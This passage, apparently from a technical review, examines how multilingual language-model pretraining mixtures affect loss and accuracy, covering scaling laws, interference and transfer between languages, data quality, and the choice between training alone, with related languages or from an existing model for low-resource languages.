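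A smaller exponent also doesn't mean that increasing model size helps less, because the constant A changes too. As the model grows from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the model-size term for English falls by 0.15 in the single-language law and by 0.33 in the 420-language law.

In every fitted law, the exponent for model size equals the one for data. The fit evidently tied them together, so a change in how the loss responds to data would alter both. The estimates are also unstable, since switching to a multilingual vocabulary was enough to raise the English exponent from 0.41 to 0.63 and lower the French one from 0.64 to 0.45. The table therefore neither refutes nor supports a constant exponent.

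### Which law chooses the best mixture?

A law that predicts losses well should also be useful for finding a good mixture, and Cao and colleagues tested this. They used several methods to choose shares for ten languages, trained a model with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of each mixture, and added up the ten losses. The table combines some of the languages to save space.

| Mixture | English, German | French, Spanish | Chinese | Japanese, Korean | Finnish, Croatian, Malay | Total loss |
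|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 40% | 3% | 20% | 24% | 14% | 24.108 |
| Uniform | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 24.440 |
| Temperature 2 | 28% | 26% | 19% | 16% | 11% | 24.683 |
| FamilyLaw | 28% | 4% | 12% | 22% | 34% | 24.749 |
| ATLAS | 3% | 7% | 3% | 51% | 35% | 25.353 |
| Common Crawl | 70% | 13% | 7% | 9% | 1% | 25.491 |

Uniform sampling, which needs no law, beat every law except ShapleyLaw, the team's own. It also beat two general formulas for mixing data, which scored 25.330 and 25.544. One of these was from Shukor and colleagues. ShapleyLaw beat uniform sampling by 0.033 per language, or 1.4%, while the ATLAS mixture was worse than uniform by 0.091 per language. When the team weighted each loss by the inverse of its single-language value and chose new mixtures, ShapleyLaw and uniform sampling again came first and second, and FamilyLaw moved up to third, just ahead of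 temperature 2.

The conditions suited uniform sampling because every language counted equally and even Malay, with 12 billion tokens, had enough text to fill a tenth of the run without repetition. ATLAS was at a disadvantage because its discount for repeated text had almost no effect. Only three of the ten languages have published ATLAS constants, so Cao and colleagues presumably had to refit the law to their own runs, which meant estimating more constants per language than ShapleyLaw requires. The trial also covers only one model size, with one run per mixture. It is fair evidence against using ATLAS to calculate exact shares, but it is less relevant to the advice in Longpre and colleagues' January 2026 summary to choose companion languages from a table of measured transfer between pairs.

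ShapleyLaw values a language's text by adding up the reductions in predicted loss that a little more of it brings to every language it helps. English therefore receives 26% of the mixture, while French and Spanish get 1.5% each, apparently because English and German text can partly replace their own. But 1.5% is the smallest share in any mixture the laws produced, and it lies at the edge of the range that the team excluded from its random tests, so the recommendation relies on the law's predictions where there is least evidence for them.

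Small errors in a law do more harm when the law is used to search for the best mixture. The search selects for low predicted loss, so it tends to find mixtures whose loss the law underestimates, and these are often unlike anything in the data used to fit the law. Such errors have little effect on an R² calculated over ordinary mixtures.

Sedova and colleagues used each law to choose the target share, then measured how much sooner a model with the best share would have reached the same loss. They counted the training beyond that point as wasted. The R² values below are for German, with each law fitted to the first half of training and tested on the second half.

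| Law | R² | Median training wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Their repetition-aware law | 0.95 | 26% |
| A law in which text gradually loses its value | 0.72 | 31% |
| A law that treats both languages as one pool | −40.7 | 47% |
| A law that ignores repetition | 0.78 | 88% |

The law that ignores repetition predicted losses far better than the single-pool law, on German and on the three other kinds of data tested, but it led to much worse mixtures. It gives the hundredth pass over a text the same value as the first, so its mixtures contain too much of the scarce language. Even the best law's mixtures wasted over three quarters of the training in a tenth of cases.

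The best share can also change as a model grows. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, combined 200 million distinct tokens of Arabic with plentiful English. The best Arabic share was 33% for a model with 380 million parameters, 14% at 600 million and 10% at 1.43 billion. But the larger models also trained for longer, so the best number of passes over the Arabic text didn't fall with the share. It was about 20, 20 and 50. Using the smallest model's 33% for the largest would have meant about 160 passes. FamilyLaw and ShapleyLaw, which can give the same mixture at every scale, are unsuitable for a language with this little text.

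It is also hard to decide what the mixture should optimise. Cao and colleagues repeated their trial with five European languages and HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. A model trained on ShapleyLaw's mixture, which was now 96% English, scored an average of 0.356 across the five languages, compared with 0.355 for a mixture copied from the FineWeb-2 web corpus (90% English) and 0.343 for uniform sampling. In the ten-language trial, FineWeb-2's proportions had produced the highest total loss, 27.133.

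Jeha and colleagues found a similar gap between loss and accuracy. Adding English improved the loss on Arabic as much as having 2 to 3 times as much distinct Arabic text would. For accuracy on science questions translated into Arabic, the equivalent was 2 to 13 times as much text, with the largest gains in the largest models. Relying on a law fitted only to the loss may therefore lead developers to include too little English when training a model that has to answer questions in Arabic.

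## Is it the number of languages, the small share or the missing data that hurts?

Adding languages to a training run of fixed length gives the model more to learn and leaves each original language with a smaller share and less text. FamilyLaw, ShapleyLaw and the main ATLAS formula leave out the number of languages, K, but Longpre and colleagues also fitted a separate law that includes it.

### A law for the number of languages

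The law adds a power of K to each term of the standard law:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β

With one language (K = 1), the formula reduces to the standard law. A positive φ means that a model trained on more languages needs more parameters to reach the same loss. The sign of ψ shows whether the other languages help or hurt the target language when its own token count stays the same. If ψ is negative, their text replaces some of the target text the model would otherwise need, and if it is positive, they interfere and the model needs more target text.

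The team fitted the law to models of 11 sizes trained on 12 evenly sampled mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, and to models trained on one or two languages. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so added languages take up model capacity, but training on one language also helps slightly with the others. Going from 1 language to 20 multiplies the model-size term by 20^0.11, or 1.39, and the data term by 20^(−0.04), or 0.89.

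Suppose a developer wants to support r times as many languages without raising the loss, using as little training compute as possible. Compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens. If the original model already had the cheapest combination of the two for its loss, the cheapest expansion returns each term of the law to its old value. For the model-size term, this requires

N_new / N = r^(φ/α)

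and for the data term, the tokens per language change by a factor of r^(ψ/β). The total number of tokens changes by r times that factor, or r^(1 + ψ/β).

Longpre and colleagues calculate that training on four times as many languages requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language then gets 32% fewer tokens than before (2.74/4 of the earlier amount), and transfer from the other languages compensates for the reduction.

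These figures imply φ/α ≈ 0.24 and ψ/β ≈ −0.27, so α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. The table uses these values to compare the expansion that needs the least compute with simpler ones when the number of languages quadruples. The starting point is a compute-optimal model, in which the data term is about three times the model-size term.

| Expansion | Parameters | Tokens per language | Model-size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Compute |
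|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total tokens | × 1 | × 0.25 | × 1.16 | × 1.16 | × 1.16 | × 1 |
| Same tokens per language | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.16 | × 0.95 | × 1.00 | × 4 |
| Cheapest without raising the loss | × 1.4 | × 0.69 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 3.8 |

When the length of a training run is fixed, nearly all of the harm comes from each language getting less text. If every language keeps the same number of tokens, the harm from sharing the model's capacity and the benefit of transfer between languages cancel out, even if the model is no larger.

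This cancellation depends on the starting point. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, which shrinks the data term and leaves less for transfer to improve. If the two terms were equal, quadrupling the number of languages would raise the reducible loss by about 5%, even if the number of tokens per language stayed the same.

The result also describes an average. In a representative case, Dag and colleagues found that restoring the average loss after adding languages still left the model worse at many of the original languages. A developer who follows the 1.4 and 2.74 rule should therefore check each language separately.

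### Twenty languages at 5% each

The law also implies an effective model size. With unlimited text the data term disappears, and a multilingual model matches a single-language one when their model-size terms are equal:

A / N_eff^α = A × K^φ / N^α

Solving for the effective fraction gives

N_eff / N = K^(−φ/α) ≈ K^(−0.24)

The fraction is 0.71 for 4 languages, 0.48 for 20 and 0.39 for 50. These values are calculated from the law fitted by Longpre and colleagues, who do not report them. With 20 languages, each has a 5% share, which is also the smallest share in the translation experiments of Fernandes and colleagues.

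| Setting | Rest of the mixture | Effective fraction at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral split | Any | 0.05 |
| Translation out of English | One other pair | over 0.15 |
| Translation into English | One other pair | over 0.30 |
| ATLAS law for K (calculated) | 19 other languages | about 0.48 |

In the translation experiments, text was so plentiful that the measured loss showed the effect of capacity almost directly. In the ATLAS experiments, text was limited, so the fraction depends on how the fit divided each loss between too few parameters and too little text. A slightly different division would change the fraction, so these results don't establish that pretraining shares parameters three times as well as translation out of English.

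The choice of comparison matters even more. Suppose a compute-optimal single-language model and a 20-language model have the same size and train on the same total number of tokens. With the data term included, the ATLAS law gives the multilingual model an effective fraction of about 0.13. If both models instead train on the same number of target-language tokens, the fraction is about 0.9, because transfer offsets most of the lost capacity. The value of 0.48 lies between these two because it leaves out both the missing target-language text and transfer.

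The mixtures also differ. A translation pair with a 5% share was trained alongside one other pair with 95%, and in Dai and Zheng's theory, competition for capacity alone gives the smaller pair more than its proportional share. When 20 similar languages have equal shares, competition alone would give each exactly 0.05 of the capacity. A fraction of 0.48 therefore requires the languages to use many of the same parameters.

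Fernandes and colleagues also exclude the embedding tables from their parameter counts, whereas Longpre and colleagues include them. In the smallest ATLAS model, the embedding table for 64,512 tokens holds about 8.3 million of the 9.0 million parameters.

A more basic problem with interpreting the exponent φ is that all the ATLAS mixtures in this fit were even, so every language's share p was exactly 1/K. The effective fraction K^(−0.24) could just as well be p^0.24. Because training length varied, the experiments can separate out the effect of missing text, but they can't show whether the remaining penalty comes from the number of languages or from the small share. Separating those two requires uneven mixtures.

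### What one shared model saves

Multiplying the growth in parameters by the growth in total tokens gives the growth in training compute:

r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β) = r^0.97

If the exponent were 1, training a shared model would take as much compute as training a separate model for each language. At 0.97, it takes slightly less. Training one model on 20 languages takes about 18.3 times the compute of a single-language model with the same loss, which is 9% less than the 20 times needed for separate models. With 50 languages, the saving is 11%.

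The saving in parameters is much larger. Twenty single-language models with 500 million parameters each have 10 billion in total, while one shared model needs about 1.03 billion. The shared model takes about a tenth of the storage, but it uses roughly twice as much compute per token because it is about twice the size of each separate model.

By the same calculation, a model shared by 20 languages can also reach the single-language loss with 56% fewer tokens in each language. For a language with little text left to train on, this could matter more than compute or storage. But the law doesn't account for repeated text, so it is least reliable for those languages.

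### Does more English hurt the other languages?

Foroutan and colleagues tested the effect of a shrinking share more directly by varying the amount of English. With the total amount of text fixed, the loss on the other 29 languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the mixture. By then English had replaced 40% of those languages' text, so it probably made up for part of the reduction.

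In the runs that kept the non-English text at about 90 billion tokens, the English text grew from 22 billion tokens to 134 billion, or from 20% of the mixture to 60%. German stayed at about 6.2 billion tokens while its share fell from 5.5% to 2.7%, and Swahili stayed at about 1 billion while its share fell from 0.9% to 0.4%. The average loss on the non-English languages barely changed at either model size, 1.1 billion or 3 billion parameters.

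This is hard to reconcile with a law in which effective size is proportional to the share. Under such a law, halving the share would halve the effective size, which would raise the loss of a model with 1.1 billion parameters by at least 0.09, based on the Chinchilla constants. If the ATLAS exponents are applied to shares instead of the number of languages, the predicted loss shows almost no change. Halving the share then raises the model-size term by 8% and lowers the data term by 3%, but the data term is usually larger for languages with only a few billion tokens.

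However, the experiment measures a net effect, so English text may have improved the other languages while also taking capacity from them. The runs also grew from 112 billion to 224 billion total tokens, so keeping the other languages' loss steady took twice the compute. The other experiment better matches the situation of a developer with a fixed budget, where adding English means training on less text in the other languages.

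Accuracy on multilingual benchmarks was less sensitive than the loss. Even with a fixed total, the team found no decline in non-English accuracy as English increased. Benchmark questions may depend partly on knowledge that a model can learn from English, but a model needs to know Swahili to predict the next word in a Swahili text.

### From 25 languages to 400

In a third set of experiments, Foroutan and colleagues varied the number of languages. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were always English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest languages in the FineWeb-2 web corpus. The table shows the English loss and the number of tokens left for the 25 largest languages.

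| Languages besides English | English loss, natural distribution | English loss, temperature 3.3 | Tokens for the largest 25, natural | Tokens for the largest 25, temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 56 billion | 40 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55 billion | 31 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55 billion | 25 billion |
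| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55 billion | 22 billion |

Under the natural distribution, adding 375 languages did not change the English loss. But those languages received only about 5 billion tokens in total, an average of 14 million each. The model hardly learned them, so this is weak evidence that a model can support 400 languages without getting worse at English. Temperature sampling gave the added languages 38 billion tokens, and the English loss rose by 0.032.

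The 25 largest languages followed the same pattern. Their average loss was stable under the natural distribution and rose by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling, which cut their text by 63%. The Chinchilla constants predict a rise of about 0.34 for a cut that size if each language learns only from its own text. The missing text is therefore more than enough to explain the increase, and transfer between languages probably kept it from being larger.

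To check this, the team repeated the experiment but held earlier languages' tokens constant at each step, so when the mixture grew from 25 languages to 50, the original 25 kept all their text. Loss was again stable under the natural distribution. Under temperature sampling it still rose, but by less. Missing text in the target language therefore doesn't explain all of the penalty, though each of these comparisons only doubles the number of languages.

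These results come from very different mixtures than those in ATLAS, so they don't necessarily contradict its scaling law, in which more languages always raise the model-size term. If 25 equally sampled languages became 400, the original 25 would go from all of the training text to one sixteenth of it. Under FineWeb-2's natural distribution, the original 25 kept 92% of their tokens.

The English results also help show what φ measures, because English had the same share and token count in every run. If the number of languages itself caused the harm, the English loss should rise by about 0.1 between 25 and 400 languages, based on the ATLAS exponents and the Chinchilla constants. The measured rise was zero in one case and 0.032 in the other. The ATLAS penalty therefore seems to come mainly from smaller shares, not from the number of languages. Fernandes and colleagues found something similar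 on a much smaller scale, when laws they fitted to two translation pairs also predicted the losses of models with three.

The remaining 0.032 needs another explanation, since English lost no text and no share. Foroutan and colleagues suggest it arose because temperature sampling removed text in languages such as German and French, from which English benefits. In models they trained without English, the English loss fell as the 25 largest languages received more of the training.

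With 25 other languages, English loss was nearly the same under both distributions, at 2.678 and 2.675, but average English accuracy on benchmarks was 50.1% under the natural distribution and 43.2% under temperature sampling. Both distributions covered the same languages, so the number of languages can't explain the gap. The cause remains unclear, and evidently it doesn't show up in loss measured on web text.

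### Is poor data to blame?

Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages is not the main cause of the curse of multilinguality. They blame the model's limited capacity under the natural distribution, and data quality under temperature sampling, because this sampling increases the amount of noisy text from very small languages. Their conclusion about the number of languages is well supported, since adding hundreds of languages did no visible harm when those languages made up a small share of the training data. Their experiments don't establish the claim about quality, because none of them changed the quality of a language's text while keeping its amount constant.

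Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple ran that kind of test in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025). They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on about 210 billion tokens of English, French or an equal mixture of the two. Trained on ordinary web text from the mC4 corpus, the English-only model averaged 56.3% on six English reasoning tests and the bilingual model averaged 53.5%. In French, the bilingual model scored slightly higher than the French-only one (49.6% against 49.0%).

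The team then used machine translation to give both languages text of similar quality. They compared two corpora, FineWebEDU, which is a selection of educational web pages, and mC4, which is of lower quality. A bilingual model trained on FineWebEDU in both languages came within 1% of the best English-only model, as did an English-only model trained on a mixture of the two corpora. Mixing both the languages and the corpora lowered English performance by about 2% compared with mixing only the languages or only the corpora. Models trained only on mC4 did worse still.

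Data quality therefore matters a great deal, and a bilingual model trained on good text can almost match a dedicated one. But translation made the two halves of the training data similar in content as well as quality. The French half contained the kind of educational material that helps with English science questions, which is usually less common in French web text. The benefit may come from useful facts appearing in both languages, which is a form of transfer.

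Training length also mattered when the quality was equal. After 30,000 steps instead of 200,000, the bilingual model was 2 to 2.5% behind the English-only model. Missing text would produce this pattern. At either length, the bilingual model has seen half as much English, but halving the text hurts less as training continues. Under the Chinchilla law, this effect falls by half between 30,000 and 200,000 steps, which roughly matches the change in the measured gap.

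Seto and colleagues also trained models on Chinese and English, using a Chinese corpus of educational pages and translations in both directions. On a Chinese exam, the bilingual model built from the Chinese pages scored about 1% below the equivalent Chinese-only model. It still did better than a Chinese-only model trained on translated English pages, which suggests that translating good English text doesn't replace text on Chinese subjects.

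The main evidence from 2026 is *ÜberWeb*, by Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Curating only the English half, through filtering, selection and synthetic rewriting, improved scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to the original scores. When the English half was already curated, also curating the other half improved English scores in 12 of 13 cases, by an average of 1.2%. Curating both halves raised non-English scores by 16.9% compared with no curation.

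Carranza and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality results from correctable faults in the data. Their comparisons don't establish this, because they include no single-language models trained on the same curated text. Better text should improve those models too, possibly by as much as it improves a multilingual one. The experiments show that good text in one language helps another, but they don't show that multilingual models have caught up with single-language ones.

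The larger runs have the same limitation. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were trained on 1 trillion tokens, and 13 non-English languages shared 7.75% of them, or about 6 billion tokens each. The models were competitive on multilingual tests with open models that had used 4 to 10 times as much compute, so a share of about 0.6% per language can produce a useful model. However, the open models differed in many ways besides data quality, so the comparison can't show how much the small share reduced performance.

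A theoretical argument also favours causes other than capacity. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) study how many dimensions a model needs for the vectors that represent meanings. They require every language to have the same pattern of similarities between concepts, and translations of a concept to lie closer together than different concepts do. Their construction joins a vector for the concept to a short vector for the language. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and as few as 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

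The proof rules out one possible obstacle, a lack of room for the meanings of many languages in one space. It gives much less information about how many parameters a model needs. A model has to learn Hungarian words and grammar before it can place a Hungarian sentence in that space, and it has to turn the vectors back into text to write Hungarian. The proof also shows that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. Bafna and colleagues attribute the observed curse to real data and training conditions, which could include limited compute as well as poor text.

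Dag and colleagues provide more direct evidence that capacity matters. They used the same FineWeb-2 corpus as Foroutan and colleagues and almost the same sampling temperature. As in the comparison of 12 and 200 languages described earlier, the original 12 kept the same number of tokens. Their mixture-of-experts models stored more parameters than the ordinary ones but did about the same amount of computation per token. Using 32 experts (alternative blocks of parameters) reduced the loss penalty of going from 12 to 200 languages by 83%. The direction of the effect was the same when the team repeated the main comparison with other random seeds.

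The noisy text in the added languages was the same with or without experts, so noise alone can't explain a penalty that mostly disappears when the model has more parameters. But separate experts may also keep noisy text from interfering with the parameters that other languages use, in which case poor data and limited capacity would cause the penalty together.

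## When is a low-resource language better off in a multilingual model?

Much of the penalty for adding languages comes from training on less text in each one. For a language with only a million tokens, almost no text has to be cut, because even a small training run can include all of it and still have room for other languages. The effect of adding those languages then depends on whether their text helps the model learn the small language or interferes with it.

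In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of this question, training more than 10,000 small models on 252 languages. They found that adding text in other languages can help as much as adding up to a third more text in the target language, but only when the target language has very little text of its own.

### What a small language gains

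For each target language, the team used 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, depending on how much text existed. All 252 languages had enough for the smallest size and 28 had enough for the largest. The team then added 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, divided equally among either the ten languages most similar to the target or the ten least similar, judged by grammar, geography and shared vocabulary. The multilingual models had about 8.7, 19.8 or 45.8 million parameters, including embeddings.

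The amount of target-language text stayed the same when other text was added, so a reduction in target-language text can't explain any decline. Each target language also kept its own tokenizer in every model, which removes the usual disadvantage of a vocabulary built for many languages.

The team expressed each result as an equivalent amount of text in the target language. If a multilingual model trained on 1 million tokens of that language reaches the loss that a single-language model of the same size would reach with 1.2 million, adding the other languages helped as much as adding 20% more text in the target language.

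For languages with 1 million tokens of training text, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped the largest models as much as having 33% more text in the language itself. Adding 10 million tokens had essentially no effect, and adding a billion was equivalent to 22% more text. In the smallest models, the largest gain was equivalent to 12% more text. For languages with 10 million tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages made the results worse in all but the largest models.

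Languages with plenty of text did worse with multilingual training at every model size. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages hurt performance about as much as removing 63% of its own text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest. The larger loss in smaller models suggests that they lacked capacity. Foroutan and colleagues found almost no harm from adding English to a fixed amount of other text, but their models had at least 1.1 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as the largest models here.

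The 88% may look worse than the change in loss it describes. A very small model learns little from extra text once it reaches capacity, so even a slight rise in its loss corresponds to a large cut in text. For a language with 1 million tokens, a third more text is only about 330,000 tokens, the length of two or three novels. Getting that benefit took 100 times as much text in other languages, and Chang and colleagues point out that it may be more practical to collect more text in the target language.

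Adding similar languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the low-resource language, compared with up to 22% for dissimilar languages. Syntactic similarity seemed to matter most. It accounted for 24.2% of the variation in results, and including geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. However, the three measures overlap, and syntactic similarity may partly reflect common descent.

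For languages with abundant text, similarity had the opposite effect, with similar languages doing slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. The team found this surprising and did not establish a cause. One possibility is that similar languages share more tokens with the target language but use them differently, which would matter more once the model has enough text to learn those tokens well.

### Which languages help each other?

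Adding ten languages at once doesn't show which of them helped. Longpre and colleagues measured individual pairs with a bilingual transfer score. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on equal amounts of the target language and a second language, and counted the total tokens, T, that it needed to reach that loss. The score is

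score = (2 × 42 billion − T) / 42 billion

If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If the score is −0.23, T is 2.23 × 42 billion, or 93.7 billion tokens. Half of these, 46.8 billion, are in the target language, which is 11.5% more than the single-language model needs.

A positive score means that the bilingual model needs less target-language text to reach the same loss. It needs fewer tokens in total only if the score exceeds 1.

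The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a typical second language did some harm even when it used the same script. By the same calculation, −0.39 means 19.5% more target-language text. Sharing a language family also raised scores, but by less than sharing a script. The clearest gains were between close relatives, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay.

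One language often helps another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the score in one direction and the score in the other was −0.11, so one score is almost no use for predicting the other. Scores were similar in both directions for French and Spanish and for Russian and Ukrainian, but very different for Chinese and Farsi.

Most of these scores are estimates. The full matrix covers 38 languages, or about 1,400 pairs counted in both directions, but the team directly measured at most 90 of those pairs, all among ten languages. For the rest, the team fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how the loss on the others changed, and trained a statistical model to predict transfer scores from those changes. The estimates did well in tests on the measured pairs, with an R² of 0.85.

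However, the ten measured languages were all high- or medium-resource, and Hindi had the least data among those whose corpus sizes the paper lists. Urdu and Pashto score badly with every other language in the matrix, but no bilingual training run tested either. The 42-billion-token baseline also far exceeds the data available for a low-resource language. Swahili has 770 million tokens in MADLAD-400, the paper's corpus, so reaching 42 billion would take about 55 passes. The paper reports that transfer scores improve when training is shorter, so the negative averages are compatible with the gains that Chang and colleagues found at 1 million tokens.

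### Does script matter more than family?

In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained a model for every pair among 83 languages. To keep the computation manageable, they used two-layer encoders trained to fill in masked words, with a million sentences per language. They measured the relative change in a language's loss when a second language was added to the training data, as Shaham and colleagues did for translation.

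Every score was negative except the one for Bosnian, which gained slightly from Croatian. But every model trained for the same 10,000 steps, so if the two languages had equal shares, each received half as much training as it would have alone. The negative scores therefore don't show that almost all languages interfere with one another. Longpre and colleagues allow for the reduced training by setting zero at the point where a two-language model needs twice as many tokens as a single-language model, so their negative scores are better evidence of interference.

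Languages that shared a script tended to interfere less with each other, but languages from the same family did not. Some languages, such as Welsh, were easily harmed by others but did little harm themselves. Low-resource languages were both more easily harmed and more harmful to others, even though every language had the same number of sentences. Alastruey and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the text in those languages.

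To check whether the scores carried over to larger models, the team trained 24-layer models and tested how well they classified users' requests. A Greek-only model was 45.8% accurate. Accuracy averaged 42.7% when the model was also trained on one language that the matrix rated as less harmful, and 40.2% when that language was rated as more harmful. With four added languages, the choice of languages hardly mattered. Accuracy was 36.4% for the less harmful group and 36.2% for the more harmful group, both more than 9 points below the Greek-only model.

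In both matrices, then, sharing a script matters more than belonging to the same family, while in the 252-language experiments, similar grammar matters more than shared vocabulary. The tokenizers may explain the difference. In both matrices, all languages used one multilingual vocabulary, so languages with the same script could share many tokens. Chang and colleagues gave each target language its own tokenizer, which probably made the writing system less important. They also did not test script separately.

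In a larger experiment, Foroutan and colleagues found that sharing a script or language family gave little advantage until text became scarce. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on two groups of languages, one mostly Slavic and one written in Cyrillic. They added English, Russian or an equal mixture of the two as a helper language and gradually increased the helper's share of the training data. Russian is Slavic and uses Cyrillic, so it should have been the better helper for both groups.

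English and Russian worked about equally well up to a share of 50%. Russian was slightly better from 60%, when the other languages had much less text left. The mixture of English and Russian gave the lowest loss for both groups. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English text helps because it covers a wide range of subjects, while Russian helps because it resembles the other languages.

This test can't separate the effect of family from that of script, because six languages, including Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Serbian, belong to both groups. Its results are also average losses, which could hide differences between languages such as Belarusian and Kazakh. But the result at high helper shares fits the 252-language experiments, in which similar languages helped most when the target language had little text.

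### How often should training repeat scarce text?

Even with good helper languages, a developer has to decide how many times to repeat the target language's own text. Temperature sampling doesn't control this directly. In a trillion-token run at the common temperature of 3.33, it repeats the text of the smallest languages in the mC4 web corpus more than 100 times.

UniMax, Chung and colleagues' method for capping the number of passes over each language's data, starts with the smallest language and calculates an equal share of the training budget. If that share would exceed the cap, the language gets only the capped amount. The method then moves to the next smallest language and divides the remaining budget equally among the languages left.

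For example, three languages might have 1 billion, 9 billion and 90 billion tokens of text, with a training budget of 50 billion tokens and a cap of five passes over each language's text. An equal share would be 16.7 billion tokens each, but the cap limits the smallest language to 5 billion. The other two can split the remaining 45 billion equally, because 22.5 billion is only 2.5 passes over the middle language's text. The table compares this allocation with the one under a cap of one pass.

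| Language's text | Share, cap of 5 | Passes | Share, cap of 1 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 10% | 5 | 2% | 1 |
| 9 billion tokens | 45% | 2.5 | 18% | 1 |
| 90 billion tokens | 45% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.44 |

On question answering, UniMax had a higher average score than sampling at temperatures of 1 and 3.33 at all three model sizes. It did better on Swahili than sampling at a temperature of 3.33, even though the model saw fewer Swahili examples. Scores for the languages with the most text also fell little. English made up 47.7% of the training data with natural sampling and about 1% with UniMax, but its score was only about 1% better with natural sampling.

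The best cap on passes is less clear, because the average scores were too close to separate the options: 82.2 with one pass, 81.5 with five and 81.8 with ten. Those scores were also averaged over nine languages, and a cap of one would give a very small language almost no share of a long training run. Jeha and colleagues' best mixtures of Arabic and English used 20 to 50 passes over the Arabic text. A low cap is a cautious choice for a model that serves many languages, but it may rule out useful training when one small language is the main concern.

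Repeating training data also repeats its faults, such as mislabelled documents. Chung and colleagues cite an audit in which only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. They responded by requiring higher confidence from the language-identification program before accepting a document. For some languages, removing mislabelled text may matter more than choosing between five and ten passes over the data.

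### Train alone, with relatives or from an existing model?

A developer who cares about only one language can train a small model on that language alone. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) did this for 350 languages in *Goldfish*, training models with up to 125 million parameters on at most the equivalent of 1 gigabyte of English text per language, or about 200 million tokens.

These models predicted text better than XGLM, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters, in 60 of the 102 languages both covered. They also beat MaLA-500, which has 10 billion parameters, in 111 of 175. On a grammar test in 74 languages, they averaged 78.8%, slightly above the 78.0% of Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But on reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, their scores were close to chance.

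The results show how poorly some large models perform in low-resource languages, but they are weaker evidence against multilingual training itself. BLOOM, also in the comparison, was trained on 1.61 terabytes of text, of which only 0.07 megabytes was in Akan, a language with 8.1 million native speakers. A model trained on so little Akan would do badly in it however well languages share parameters. Chang and colleagues expect that adding closely related languages would improve the Goldfish models, but they left those languages out to keep the models comparable.

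The second option is to train with a few related languages, and the main evidence for it is the 33% gain at 1 million tokens. The third is to take an existing model and continue training it on text in the target language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The existing model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages.

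Further training was ahead at first, and training from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The next table shows how many passes over each language's text in MADLAD-400 would reach each end of that range.

| Language | Text available | Passes to reach 144 billion | Passes to reach 283 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 363 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.8 |
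| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 18 | 36 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 187 | 368 |

A developer could reasonably train a French model from scratch. A Swahili model trained from scratch would need hundreds of passes over the same text to overtake the existing multilingual model, and it would probably stop improving long before then. Further training of a multilingual model is therefore the better choice for almost any low-resource language, provided that a suitable model exists. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model. The result also depends on how much that model has already learned, and a model trained from scratch would probably overtake a weaker one sooner. Here, Swahili made up 0.72% of the trillion tokens in the multilingual model's original training, or about nine passes over the Swahili corpus, so further training on that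 corpus would only repeat text.

The starting model can be monolingual. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) started with English models of 180 million and 572 million parameters and continued training them on either one of 12 other languages or all 12 together. Each language had the same amount of text in both setups, with a UniMax cap of six passes over its data.

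The single-language versions usually did better on grammar and on predicting separate sentences, but the larger multilingual versions often did better on whole paragraphs for the lower-resource languages. Northern Sámi, which had the least text at 75 million tokens, gained most consistently from multilingual training. It made up about 0.1% of the target-language text in the multilingual run, while its relatives Finnish and Estonian made up nearly half. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from those two.

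Both kinds of adapted model performed well against much larger multilingual models, including 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. In eight of the 13 languages tested, among them Swahili, Shona and Zulu, even the 180-million-parameter adapted models did about as well as the larger models or better. The larger models did better on some measures in English, Swedish, Persian, Pashto and Central Kurdish. These tests covered grammar and text prediction, so they don't show that a small adapted model can answer questions as well as a large one.

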